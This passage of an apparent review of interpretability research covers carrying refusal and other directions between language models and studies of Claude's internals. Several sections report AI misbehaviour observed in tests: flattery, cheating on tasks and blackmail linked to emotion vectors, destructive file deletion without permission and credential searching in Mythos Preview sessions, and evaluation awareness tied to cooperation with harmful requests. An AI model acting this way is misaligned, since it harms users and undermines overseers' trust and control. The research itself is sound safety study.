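The largest test of this method is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs of source and target. They carried three tools:

- The refusal direction came from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They added it to the target's activations and counted refusals of other harmless requests.
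- The correctness direction came from 50 questions with known answers. It is the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, and it picks the candidate answer whose activation extends furthest along it. They tested it on ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.
- The sentiment probe came from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, and classifies new reviews.

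The researchers measured success by recovery, which is the carried tool's effect divided by the effect of the target model's own tool. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 52% with its own refusal direction added, and 27% with a carried one. Recovery is then (27 − 2) / (52 − 2), or 50%.

Recovery depended mostly on which texts Armstrong and colleagues used to fit the map. They fitted the general map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. For other maps, they added prompts like those the tool works on, or used them instead. For the refusal direction, for example, these were harmful and harmless requests. The sentiment column shows accuracy, which was 89.5% for the targets' own probes, while chance is 50%.

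| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

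A negative figure means the tool picked the right answer less often than the target's own probabilities did. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise average recovery from 54% to 102%. Across 500 runs with different pairs and random draws of prompts, recovery was at least 80% in 97% of the runs and 44% in the weakest. The 102% average comes from one steering strength per target, and recovery over the whole range of strengths was 95%, so the higher figure doesn't show that carried directions are better than native ones.

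Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, and so did random source directions sent through the general map. The effect of a carried refusal direction therefore can't be explained by the size of the disturbance alone.

Once the map included task prompts, model size and family made almost no difference to how well refusal directions transferred. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama steered the 70-billion-parameter one with 101% recovery, and the reverse gave 96%. Source size did matter on ARC, where the two smallest source models recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters averaged 86% or more.

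Removing a carried direction worked less well than adding one, with 82% recovery. The test removes a single direction from every layer, so a vector estimated halfway through the network has to match the target's direction in every other layer too. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a separate map for each layer and removed each layer's own carried direction, recovery rose to 101%.

They interpret the refusal result as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. The 102% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because fitting a map on harmful and harmless requests already uses the target's activations on both. The difference between the target's average activations on the harmful and harmless requests, computed from the same 32 prompts, is itself a working refusal direction, with 97% recovery. A map that fits those prompts well will therefore send the source's direction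 close to it. The random source directions went through only the general map, so they don't rule out that a map fitted on harmful prompts turns many different source directions into something like refusal.

The 54% is better evidence of what the models share, because that map used none of the harmful requests. It is an average across target models, with results ranging from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B.

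### Why the map's texts matter

Armstrong and colleagues explain the role of the texts with a short calculation. Suppose the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, so that Y = XA apart from noise. The ideal translation of a direction r is then rA. Substituting XA for Y in the formula for W shows that the fitted map gives, on average, rSA, where

S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX

All the systematic error comes from S. If the source's dimensions vary independently, S multiplies each one by s / (s + λ), where s is the sum of that dimension's squared values over all the texts. Dimensions that vary a lot stay nearly unchanged, and those that hardly vary shrink towards zero.

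Suppose A is the identity, so the two models are the same and a perfect translation would change nothing. The source has two dimensions whose summed squares are 100 and 1, and the penalty is 10. The map keeps 100/110, or 0.91, of the first dimension and 1/11, or 0.09, of the second. A tool that points equally along both dimensions, (1, 1), becomes (0.91, 0.09), a turn of about 39 degrees. If researchers add texts until both sums are 100, the tool becomes (0.91, 0.91), which points the right way but is slightly short, and rescaling fixes the length.

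A tool can therefore fail to transfer even between identical models. Before concluding that two models differ, researchers need to check whether the map's texts vary along the tool. The coverage score measures this:

c = ‖rS‖ / ‖r‖

It is 0.65 for the uneven data in the example and 0.91 for the even data. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the angle θ between the carried tool and the ideal one, again averaging out noise, satisfies

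sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

Here, κ is at least 1 and depends on how much the true correspondence A stretches the tool compared with other directions. In the example κ is 1, so the formula allows an error of up to 50 degrees for the uneven data and 25 degrees for the even data. The actual errors were 39 and 0 degrees. A score below 1 is therefore a warning, but the tool may still transfer without error.

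Across more than 16,000 runs, coverage had a rank correlation with recovery of 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and correctness, and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, coverage worked almost like a threshold, with runs at 0.95 or above recovering 99% on average and runs below 0.8 recovering 4%. Mathematics problems vary little along whatever separates harmful from harmless requests, and the GSM8K map had an average coverage of 0.46.

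A map's texts must produce the kind of activation that the tool reads, and texts on the same topic may not. The general map's texts included 600 ARC questions, yet the map recovered only 16% of the ARC effect. Those questions appeared without answers, while the correctness direction reads a question followed by a candidate answer.

Coverage also explains an earlier negative result. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found that maps fitted on one domain fail on others. The later study repeated this using R², which is 1 for a map that predicts perfectly and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. Maps fitted on a single domain scored 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. One map fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47, almost as high as the single-domain maps did on their own domains. But a map fitted on eight domains still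 scored −0.62 on the ninth, so a broad collection of texts doesn't guarantee that a map will work on a new domain. Poor coverage may also be why vectors for less common languages transferred badly between the Gemma models.

Coverage didn't predict which source would work best for a given target. To choose a source, Armstrong and colleagues inserted each candidate's translated activations into the target and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed the predictions least raised refusal recovery under the general map from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

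### When random directions do as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got results that seem to contradict this. He studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, here writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. He trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on this task and computed a misalignment direction in each by subtracting the original model's average activations from the retrained model's. He measured misalignment by counting how many replies to 115 prompts, most not about programming, contained stray code. This is only one symptom, since a harmful reply need not contain code.

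Subtracting a model's own direction lowered the count by 21 to 51 replies. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length had little effect. Syed then fitted ridge maps to carry directions between the models, and subtracted the carried directions. In six of the 12 pairs, the count fell by 13 to 46 replies. The direction from Qwen, for example, cut Llama's count from 79 to 33. But in all six pairs, a random direction had at least half the effect of the carried one, and Syed describes the two effects as comparable. He concludes that carried directions can influence behaviour across model families, but do so by disrupting the target model generally.

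Syed fitted his maps on 115 prompts, whereas Armstrong and colleagues used 5,400 questions for their general map. The misalignment direction runs from the original models' activations to the retrained models' activations, but Syed fitted his maps only on the original models' activations, so their coverage may have been poor. He also worked at the last layer, where Armstrong and colleagues found that maps predict less well than in the middle layers.

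The lengths of the vectors may also matter. Random directions had little effect in Llama when they were as long as Llama's own misalignment direction, but a large effect when they were as long as a carried one. The carried vectors may have been so long that almost any vector of that length would disrupt the model. Armstrong and colleagues rescaled every carried direction to the same strength as the target's own, but they didn't test a misalignment direction, so this kind of direction may still carry over less specifically than a refusal direction does.

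Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) reported that steering vectors transfer for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. But small size alone doesn't prevent transfer, since Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of their refusal steering. Agarwal's overall results are hard to interpret. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that carried vectors had an effect in 71% of cases, the models' own vectors in 68%, and a baseline in 65.7%. The models' own vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much effect vectors lose when carried to another model.

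Other evidence from larger models suggests that the effect of a transferred direction depends on which direction is carried over. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that makes a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model write shorter answers and mapped it into models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The mapped direction shortened their output by 30% to 35%, while random directions sent through the same maps lengthened it by 4% to 7%. In the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, the mapped direction also shortened output more than a direction computed in the larger model itself as a difference of averages. The larger models already answered at least 97.8% of the test questions correctly, so the test was too easy to show whether they still reasoned as well when their output was shortened.

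In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) worked with a direction related to unsafe actions taken through tools. They fitted maps only on harmless tool-use prompts, yet carried the direction to larger models of the same family, including from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B. Because they fitted the maps without harmful requests, this result avoids the main weakness of the 102% figure. However, they chose the layer and steering strength separately for each larger model.

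### Reading and steering need different translations

A direction can serve as a probe or as a steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that the two should go through different maps. A steering vector is a change in the activations, so it goes forward through the map from source to target. A probe p is a rule for scoring activations. To apply it to an activation h in the target, one can translate h back into the source's space with the reverse map M and score it there:

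p · (Mh) = (Mᵀp) · h

The right-hand side shows that Mᵀp can be used directly in the target with the same result. Ridge regression fits the forward and reverse maps separately, so they aren't inverses of each other, and the two translations generally give different vectors.

Sadeghi and Becker compared carried probes and steering vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, using directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the carried probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance, so Sadeghi and Becker describe this only as a tendency. The maps between models also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than the neutral texts they were built from, and part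 of the steering loss may be due to the neutral texts' limited coverage.

Even within one model, the best probe wasn't the best steering vector. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the simple difference between averages, at the same level of side effects. So a carried probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that the same vector will steer well. Similarly, Syed's carried directions distinguished original from retrained activations with 72% to 93% accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairs, but none of them steered specifically.

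The distinction also resolves an apparent conflict over correctness. Usama and Chang found that models share information about whether they will answer correctly, but that removing it changed very few answers. Armstrong and colleagues found that a correctness direction carries over almost completely from one model to another. However, they used the direction only to rank candidate answers from outside the model, never to steer it. The direction often ranked answers better than the model's own probabilities did, and in Qwen2.5-72B it raised accuracy on ARC from 58% to 93%. A direction can do this even if the model makes little use of the information. The result shows that correctness can be read in the same way across models, but not whether it affects how they produce answers.

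### When carrying saves labels

Carrying a refusal direction to another model saves almost no work. The map works best with a few harmful and harmless prompts, and anyone who has those prompts can compute the target model's own direction from them, with no labelling beyond sorting them into harmful and harmless. With 16 prompts of each kind, the carried direction recovered 103% and the one computed from the target recovered 97%.

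The correctness and sentiment tools are different because their labels mark which answers are right or which reviews are positive. A map between the models can use the texts without these labels, which are needed only in the source model. Armstrong and colleagues compared the carried tools with the best ones they could build in the target model from the same unlabelled texts, using the direction along which the activations varied most.

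| Tool and number of unlabelled texts | Carried | Built in the target without labels | Built in the target with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, 200 questions (recovery) | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions (recovery) | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews (points relative to the target's standard probe) | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
| Sentiment, 256 reviews (points relative to the target's standard probe) | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

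Carrying a tool over from another model clearly works better than having no labels. With very few reviews, it even works better than labelling them, because the source model's probe already draws on 100 labelled reviews. But it saves only a modest amount of labelling. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the carried ARC direction is as useful as about 25 labelled questions, which a person could label in an afternoon. Carrying a tool over is more useful when the labels took a lot of work to produce, as with descriptions for thousands of latents in a sparse autoencoder.

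### One labelled model for many others

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) aimed to reuse such descriptions. Their "Concept Atlas" is a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a short description of each. They ran 500,000 stretches of text through Gemma and a second model, recorded how strongly each latent and each unit of the second model responded to each stretch, and fitted a map between the two sets of responses. Orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections, worked best. Unlike ridge regression, it doesn't shrink directions along which responses vary little across the texts, but it has almost no data to determine where to map those directions.

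To find a concept such as chess in the second model, a researcher selects the atlas latents whose descriptions mention it and applies the map to them. This gives each unit in the second model a score for how well it matches. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best match for the chess latent was a unit in layer 3 that responded to commentary on chess games. Adding this vector of scores to the model's activations steers it towards the concept. Puri and colleagues did this without examples labelled for the concept, and they estimate that reusing an atlas reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of 10 to 100.

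When applied to the second model, the atlas lacks any concept that the autoencoder missed and any that only the second model has.

Pairwise maps also become unwieldy as the number of models grows. Eleven models need 110 of them, and a twelfth adds 22 more. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connect every model to one shared space. Each model m has an encoder Eₘ, which translates its activations into the shared space, and a decoder Dₘ, which translates back. An activation h goes from model m to model n by

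Dₙ(Eₘ(h))

Kim and colleagues trained the shared space on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each and froze it. They then attached OLMo-2-7B by fitting only an encoder and decoder for that model on unlabelled text. SharedSAE uses the same strategy for a sparse dictionary, but Kim and colleagues' shared space is dense and can hold several kinds of tool.

They trained one probe for each of nine properties on the four original models and applied it unchanged to OLMo. The probes' average AUC was 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the original models. The refusal probe scored 0.970 on OLMo, so a refusal monitor could in principle be ready as soon as a new model is attached. The bias probe was the weakest, at 0.853. The probes only read properties from a model, and their good scores don't show that steering vectors would carry over equally well.

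Kim and colleagues included only models that passed a matching test. They checked whether a ridge map could match a candidate's activation on a text to a reference model's activation on the same text, among 4,096 options, and kept the models that succeeded more than half the time. All of those scored at least 90%, and the rejected ones scored at most 5%. By contrast, in the 110 pairs tested by Armstrong and colleagues, refusal carried over to every target whose own direction worked. Two models could fail the matching test and still share a refusal direction, because picking one text out of thousands requires a detailed match, while a refusal direction requires only one contrast to line up.

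### What carrying still requires

To fit any of these maps, researchers need the target model's activations on thousands of texts, or at least on a few dozen well-chosen ones, so outsiders can't fit one to a closed model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access can also look for a refusal direction in the target directly.

The tests also relied on knowledge of the target that a user of a new model might lack. Armstrong and colleagues included a model as a target only if its own tool worked. Mistral-7B refused just 9% of harmful requests, so they left it out of the refusal results. They also used each target's own direction to set the steering strength and check the layer. In Qwen2.5-72B, the model's own refusal direction had no effect at any strength halfway through the network, but three-quarters of the way through, it made the model refuse every harmless request. Someone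 with only a carried direction would have to find the right layer and strength by trial and error, and if the direction failed everywhere, they couldn't easily tell whether the map or the model was the cause.

Armstrong and colleagues carried only single directions from one model to another, and they suggest that sparse autoencoder features and circuits may need other kinds of maps. Circuits are harder to carry over than features because they consist of particular heads and the connections between them, and a map between two residual streams doesn't identify which heads in the target model do the same work.

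## What studies of production models show

Developers can examine the closed models that outsiders cannot, and some publish what they find. Their studies are the most direct evidence on whether findings from small open models hold in commercial ones. But a company usually examines a model to learn about that model, so few of these studies repeat an earlier experiment, and many use an existing method to look for something new.

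### Multiple choice at 70 billion parameters

In 2023, most circuit analysis still studied models about the size of GPT-2. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers four-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

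Lieberum and colleagues needed a large model because smaller versions of Chinchilla could not answer multiple-choice questions by letter. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, but scored 32% when the researchers instead compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer. It seemed to contain some of the knowledge but to be unable to match an answer to its letter. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 68% of the time, so the researchers looked there for the circuit that does this matching.

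The researchers calculated how much each head and MLP directly raised the score of the right letter. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced these components' outputs with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that question's answer. The "correct letter" heads, the most important group, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it. Heads in earlier layers attend to the text of the right answer and supply the information that determines which letter the later heads attend to.

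The old methods therefore worked on a much larger model, but it was harder to explain what the heads respond to. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making them worse at normal questions. They guessed that these dimensions represent position in a list, so that a query for "third item" matches the key at C. If so, the choice of letters shouldn't matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When they used numbers, Chinchilla did badly and the heads hardly attended to the labels. List position is only part of the explanation, and Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models use the same algorithm.

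Research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku allows a partial comparison. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a small set of attention heads that attend to the right option in a multiple-choice question because features for "correct answer" are active there. When they suppressed these features at the right option and added them at a wrong one, the model's answer shifted.

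Both models attend to the correct option and copy its label, but they may select that option differently. The keys in Chinchilla seem to represent mainly an option's position in the list, while the keys in Haiku seem to represent whether the option is correct. Alternatively, Haiku's heads might correspond to the earlier heads in Chinchilla, which attend to the text of the answer. The two studies used different methods and prompts, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

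### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers also tested whether sparse autoencoders work on larger models. Anthropic first showed that they could find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using the same version that customers used. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

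The autoencoders still found interpretable latents. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and many each responded to one concept in several languages and in images, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. Others responded to deception, sycophancy or security flaws in code, and steering with them changed the model's output in ways that matched their descriptions. But the dictionaries were incomplete, and about 65% of the latents in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

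The method for finding features in a one-layer toy model also worked on Sonnet, but the study did not test whether the same features recur. In its announcement of the work, Anthropic called the toy model's features "rather superficial" compared with those in Sonnet. Many of Sonnet's abstract features may have had no counterpart in the toy model, in which case a list of the toy model's features would have been a poor guide to what Sonnet contained.

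### Induction that matches by sound

Research on induction heads comes closer to testing an old finding. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for browsing what attention heads do across a large body of ordinary text, and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found induction heads in all layers. Those in early layers often match identical tokens, as in small models. Later ones match more loosely and can pair a word with its translation or its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

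In one example, a line of a poem ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam". At "gleam", a head attends to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not appeared before, so a head that matched only identical tokens would have nothing to attend to.

To explain this, Luger and colleagues wrote the attention score as a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. In ordinary induction, the largest contribution comes from a feature for the current token and a feature for "comes after that token". In the rhyming head, it came from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The QK circuit, which does the matching, therefore matched sounds instead of words. They analysed the OV circuit in the same way and found that it still copied whatever the head attended to, so a feature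 for a line break at the earlier position led the head to promote a line break as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues had seen looser matching of this kind in a 13-billion-parameter model, so the finding holds in a later commercial model. Luger and colleagues also describe what the head matches, although their evidence for the rhyming head comes from analyzing attention rather than from an ablation.

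Kamath and colleagues had already done a causal test on another prompt. It mentioned a visit to "Aunt Sally", and Haiku predicted "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Some of the heads responsible matched on a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but on fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed. Heads therefore compensate for one another in Haiku, as they do in small models, where this complicates ablations.

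Luger and colleagues point out that the usual test for induction heads does not measure looser matching, so a count based on it could miss many of the heads that do induction in a larger model.

### Heads that do more than one thing

HeadVis also showed that a head's behaviour on one task can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Earlier research on Haiku had found a head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, the same head also attends between the parts of a long word that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and between the parts of a year, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. The head's activations form a separate cluster for each behaviour, which makes Luger and colleagues fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated.

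Even a behaviour that looked simple had a limit that nothing in the researchers' examples had suggested. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, but when the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

Luger and colleagues then looked at the head that had selected answers in the multiple-choice study. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also helped the model label the sentiment of a text and write a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it copied content that other features had marked as relevant to what came next. These features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Their best guess is that the head does one general job, but they did not have a description of it precise enough to test.

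A third head attends to the odd one out. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, when one of them was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In ordinary text, though, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this rule, and some were not about places.

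Labels such as "name-mover" and "correct letter head" describe what a head does on the prompts researchers used to find it. Finding a name-mover in two models shows only that the heads do the same thing on one task, and they may do quite different things on others. Lieberum and colleagues similarly warned that their results for Chinchilla applied only to the kinds of questions they had tested.

### Features shared between languages

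Multilingual features are one of the few things researchers have compared between two models of different sizes from the same commercial developer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they suppressed the features for opposites and added synonym features they had found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language.

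To see how general this was, they ran paragraphs and their translations through the model and measured the overlap between the sets of active features:

overlap = (features active in both texts) / (features active in at least one)

The overlap between languages was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which do not share an alphabet. Anthropic says that shared circuitry increases with model scale. Two models are not much evidence for a trend, but the result suggests that someone who studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how much a larger one shares between languages.

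Anthropic's later *Circuits Updates* (September 2025) reports that the overlap also depends on the length of the text, and gives two possible explanations. Longer texts might give features more chances to be active for reasons unrelated to meaning. Or the model might represent the meaning more fully as it processes more of the text, which would increase the overlap between the two languages.

The researchers tested this by comparing the first sentences of English and French versions of a paragraph, then the last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more. The first explanation predicts no difference, since the last sentences are not longer on average than the first. In pairs from unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first, so the increase was specific to texts with the same meaning. Both results favour the second explanation.

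Anthropic presents these as preliminary results, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They support the original finding, but the amount of sharing within a model varies with the length of the text and the part examined. Researchers who want to know whether a new release shares more features between languages therefore need to compare the same parts of texts of the same length.

### Planning a rhyme in two releases

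Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku can plan a rhyme in advance. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers added features for a different word at that point in 25 poems, the second line ended with the new word in 70% of cases.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. More generally, its method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The rhyming result therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans, but not how often it does so.

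In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same first line but a different method. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

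This directly tested an older finding in a later release, and the finding held. The new method doesn't depend on the dictionary of features used for Haiku, so the agreement is unlikely to be an artefact of one tool. But the steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. The test also used a single layer and does not show whether the two models plan through the same circuit.

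### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some research on newer models applies an old recipe to a wider range of concepts. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, with a character who experiences it. They then calculated

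vₑ = mₑ − m

where mₑ is the average activation on the stories for emotion e and m is the average across all the emotions. They also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text. This is essentially the method for finding a refusal direction, with 171 groups instead of two.

The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed with the number of milligrams, even though the rest of the message stayed the same.

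To test whether the vectors influence behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activity without steering predicted the model's preferences. The vectors also affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks and used blackmail in tests.

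Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects even to the functional claim, partly because human emotions do not have such uniform neural signatures. The dispute is mainly about what to call the representations.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) challenges the evidence that these models represent emotions at all. Sofroniew and colleagues had told the model not to name the emotion in its stories, but a story about a desperate man will still contain words such as "arrest" that often occur near "desperate". The paper shows that averaging fixed word vectors, without a language model, is enough to identify emotions in text that does not name them. Identifying an emotion from the stories is therefore weak evidence of an abstract concept. The painkiller test is less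 open to this objection because only a number changes. Word vectors also cannot account for the effects of steering.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists earlier research that found similar structures, in the form of directions for positive and negative sentiment and the emotional features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The broad claim that models represent emotional content therefore holds in Sonnet 4.5. The effects on the assistant's preferences and misconduct are new findings. The study did not test whether the individual directions match those in older models.

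### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety test results. For the Claude Mythos Preview card, published in April 2026, Anthropic used several methods that researchers had developed on earlier models, including sparse autoencoders, persona vectors and the procedure for constructing emotion vectors. Most of the experiments used early versions of the model, which may differ from the final one.

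The emotion vectors affected behaviour in this model too. Anthropic took coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue from just before that point. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected, and knowing that the vectors existed would not have been enough to predict it. The method carried over from Sonnet 4.5, but researchers still had to measure how the vectors affected destructive behaviour in this model.

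Anthropic has tracked internal signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test, across more releases than any other structure in these studies. For Mythos Preview, it computed three directions from pairs of prompts that differed, for example, in whether they included an agent that recognises it is being tested. Suppressing these directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with users' harmful requests. Anthropic used the same general method for Claude Opus 4.6 and describes the Mythos Preview result as in line with previous models. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use.

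The claim has therefore held over several releases, but researchers recomputed the directions for each one. Within Mythos Preview, a probe for evaluation awareness correlated only weakly with judgements based on written descriptions of the activations. A measured change between releases could therefore come from the measuring tool as well as from the model.

When Mythos Preview broke rules, features for unsafe or forbidden actions were often active, which Anthropic interprets as some awareness that the action was unsafe or against the rules. In one case Anthropic examined closely, however, it found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong. Anthropic also reports a similar awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026.

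The Mythos Preview card also describes a session in which the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model search less, because it began to refuse. Suppressing the feature also made the model search less, because it no longer considered the risky approach. So a correct description of a feature may not predict what steering with it will do.

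The effects of individual features also often changed while Anthropic was training the pretrained model to be an assistant, although the activity of the emotion vectors stayed mostly similar. Since a feature's effects can change during one model's development, a steering result from an early snapshot needs to be tested again on the version customers use, and even more so on the next release.

### The models studied and the models in use

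The most detailed studies are of the oldest commercial models. HeadVis appeared in May 2026 but examined a model from October 2024. Anthropic also used Claude 3.5 Haiku to study whether a model withholds correct answers from users who state a harmful purpose, reusing a dictionary of features from Kamath and colleagues' work. Researchers probably keep returning to an old model partly because such tools already exist for it, and they would have to build new ones for each release.

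For newer models, the evidence consists mostly of directions, features and written descriptions of activations. These can show that a concept is present and sometimes that it affects behaviour, but they reveal little about which heads are responsible. None of these studies checked whether a particular head or latent in one Claude release had a counterpart in the next, so they do not test universality in the way experiments on open models do.

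Anthropic has also released stronger models since Mythos 5. It described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and has since replaced both with version 5.2. The studies of induction, rhyme planning and emotion vectors do not cover version 5.2. All the models in them except Chinchilla are Anthropic's, so the studies provide no direct evidence about the internals of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

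## Running old analyses again on new releases

Researchers can check whether an old result still holds by repeating the original analysis on a new model. But the outcome also depends on the method, so it helps to know how much outcomes can vary on the same model.

### An old task with a new tool

The date-range task, in which a model gives an end year for a war that is later than its starting year, comes from a 2023 analysis of GPT-2 small. The analysis found MLP neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and earlier years less likely. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied the same task in the same model with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

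Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. The researchers picked out the features that most influenced the answer to one prompt about a war that began in 1711. They then varied the starting year and recorded which end years each feature promoted.

The most influential features promoted later years and suppressed earlier ones, as the original neurons had. But some did so almost regardless of the starting year, and one promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Others did so only for a narrow range of starting years, such as 6 to 14, or only for 11. Goodfire likens the narrowest ones to entries in a lookup table. The transcoder also revealed a feature with no clear counterpart in the original analysis. It promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active just before the second half of pairs like "pros and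 cons".

The model was the same in both analyses, so these differences must come from the methods. Goodfire selected features with a single prompt, whereas the original analysis combined many, which may explain some of the untidiness. The method for scoring a feature's effect was also designed for neurons, which write to the residual stream only once. If Goodfire had used the transcoder on a new model instead, it would have been easy to mistake the same differences for a change in mechanism.

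### Many circuits for one computation

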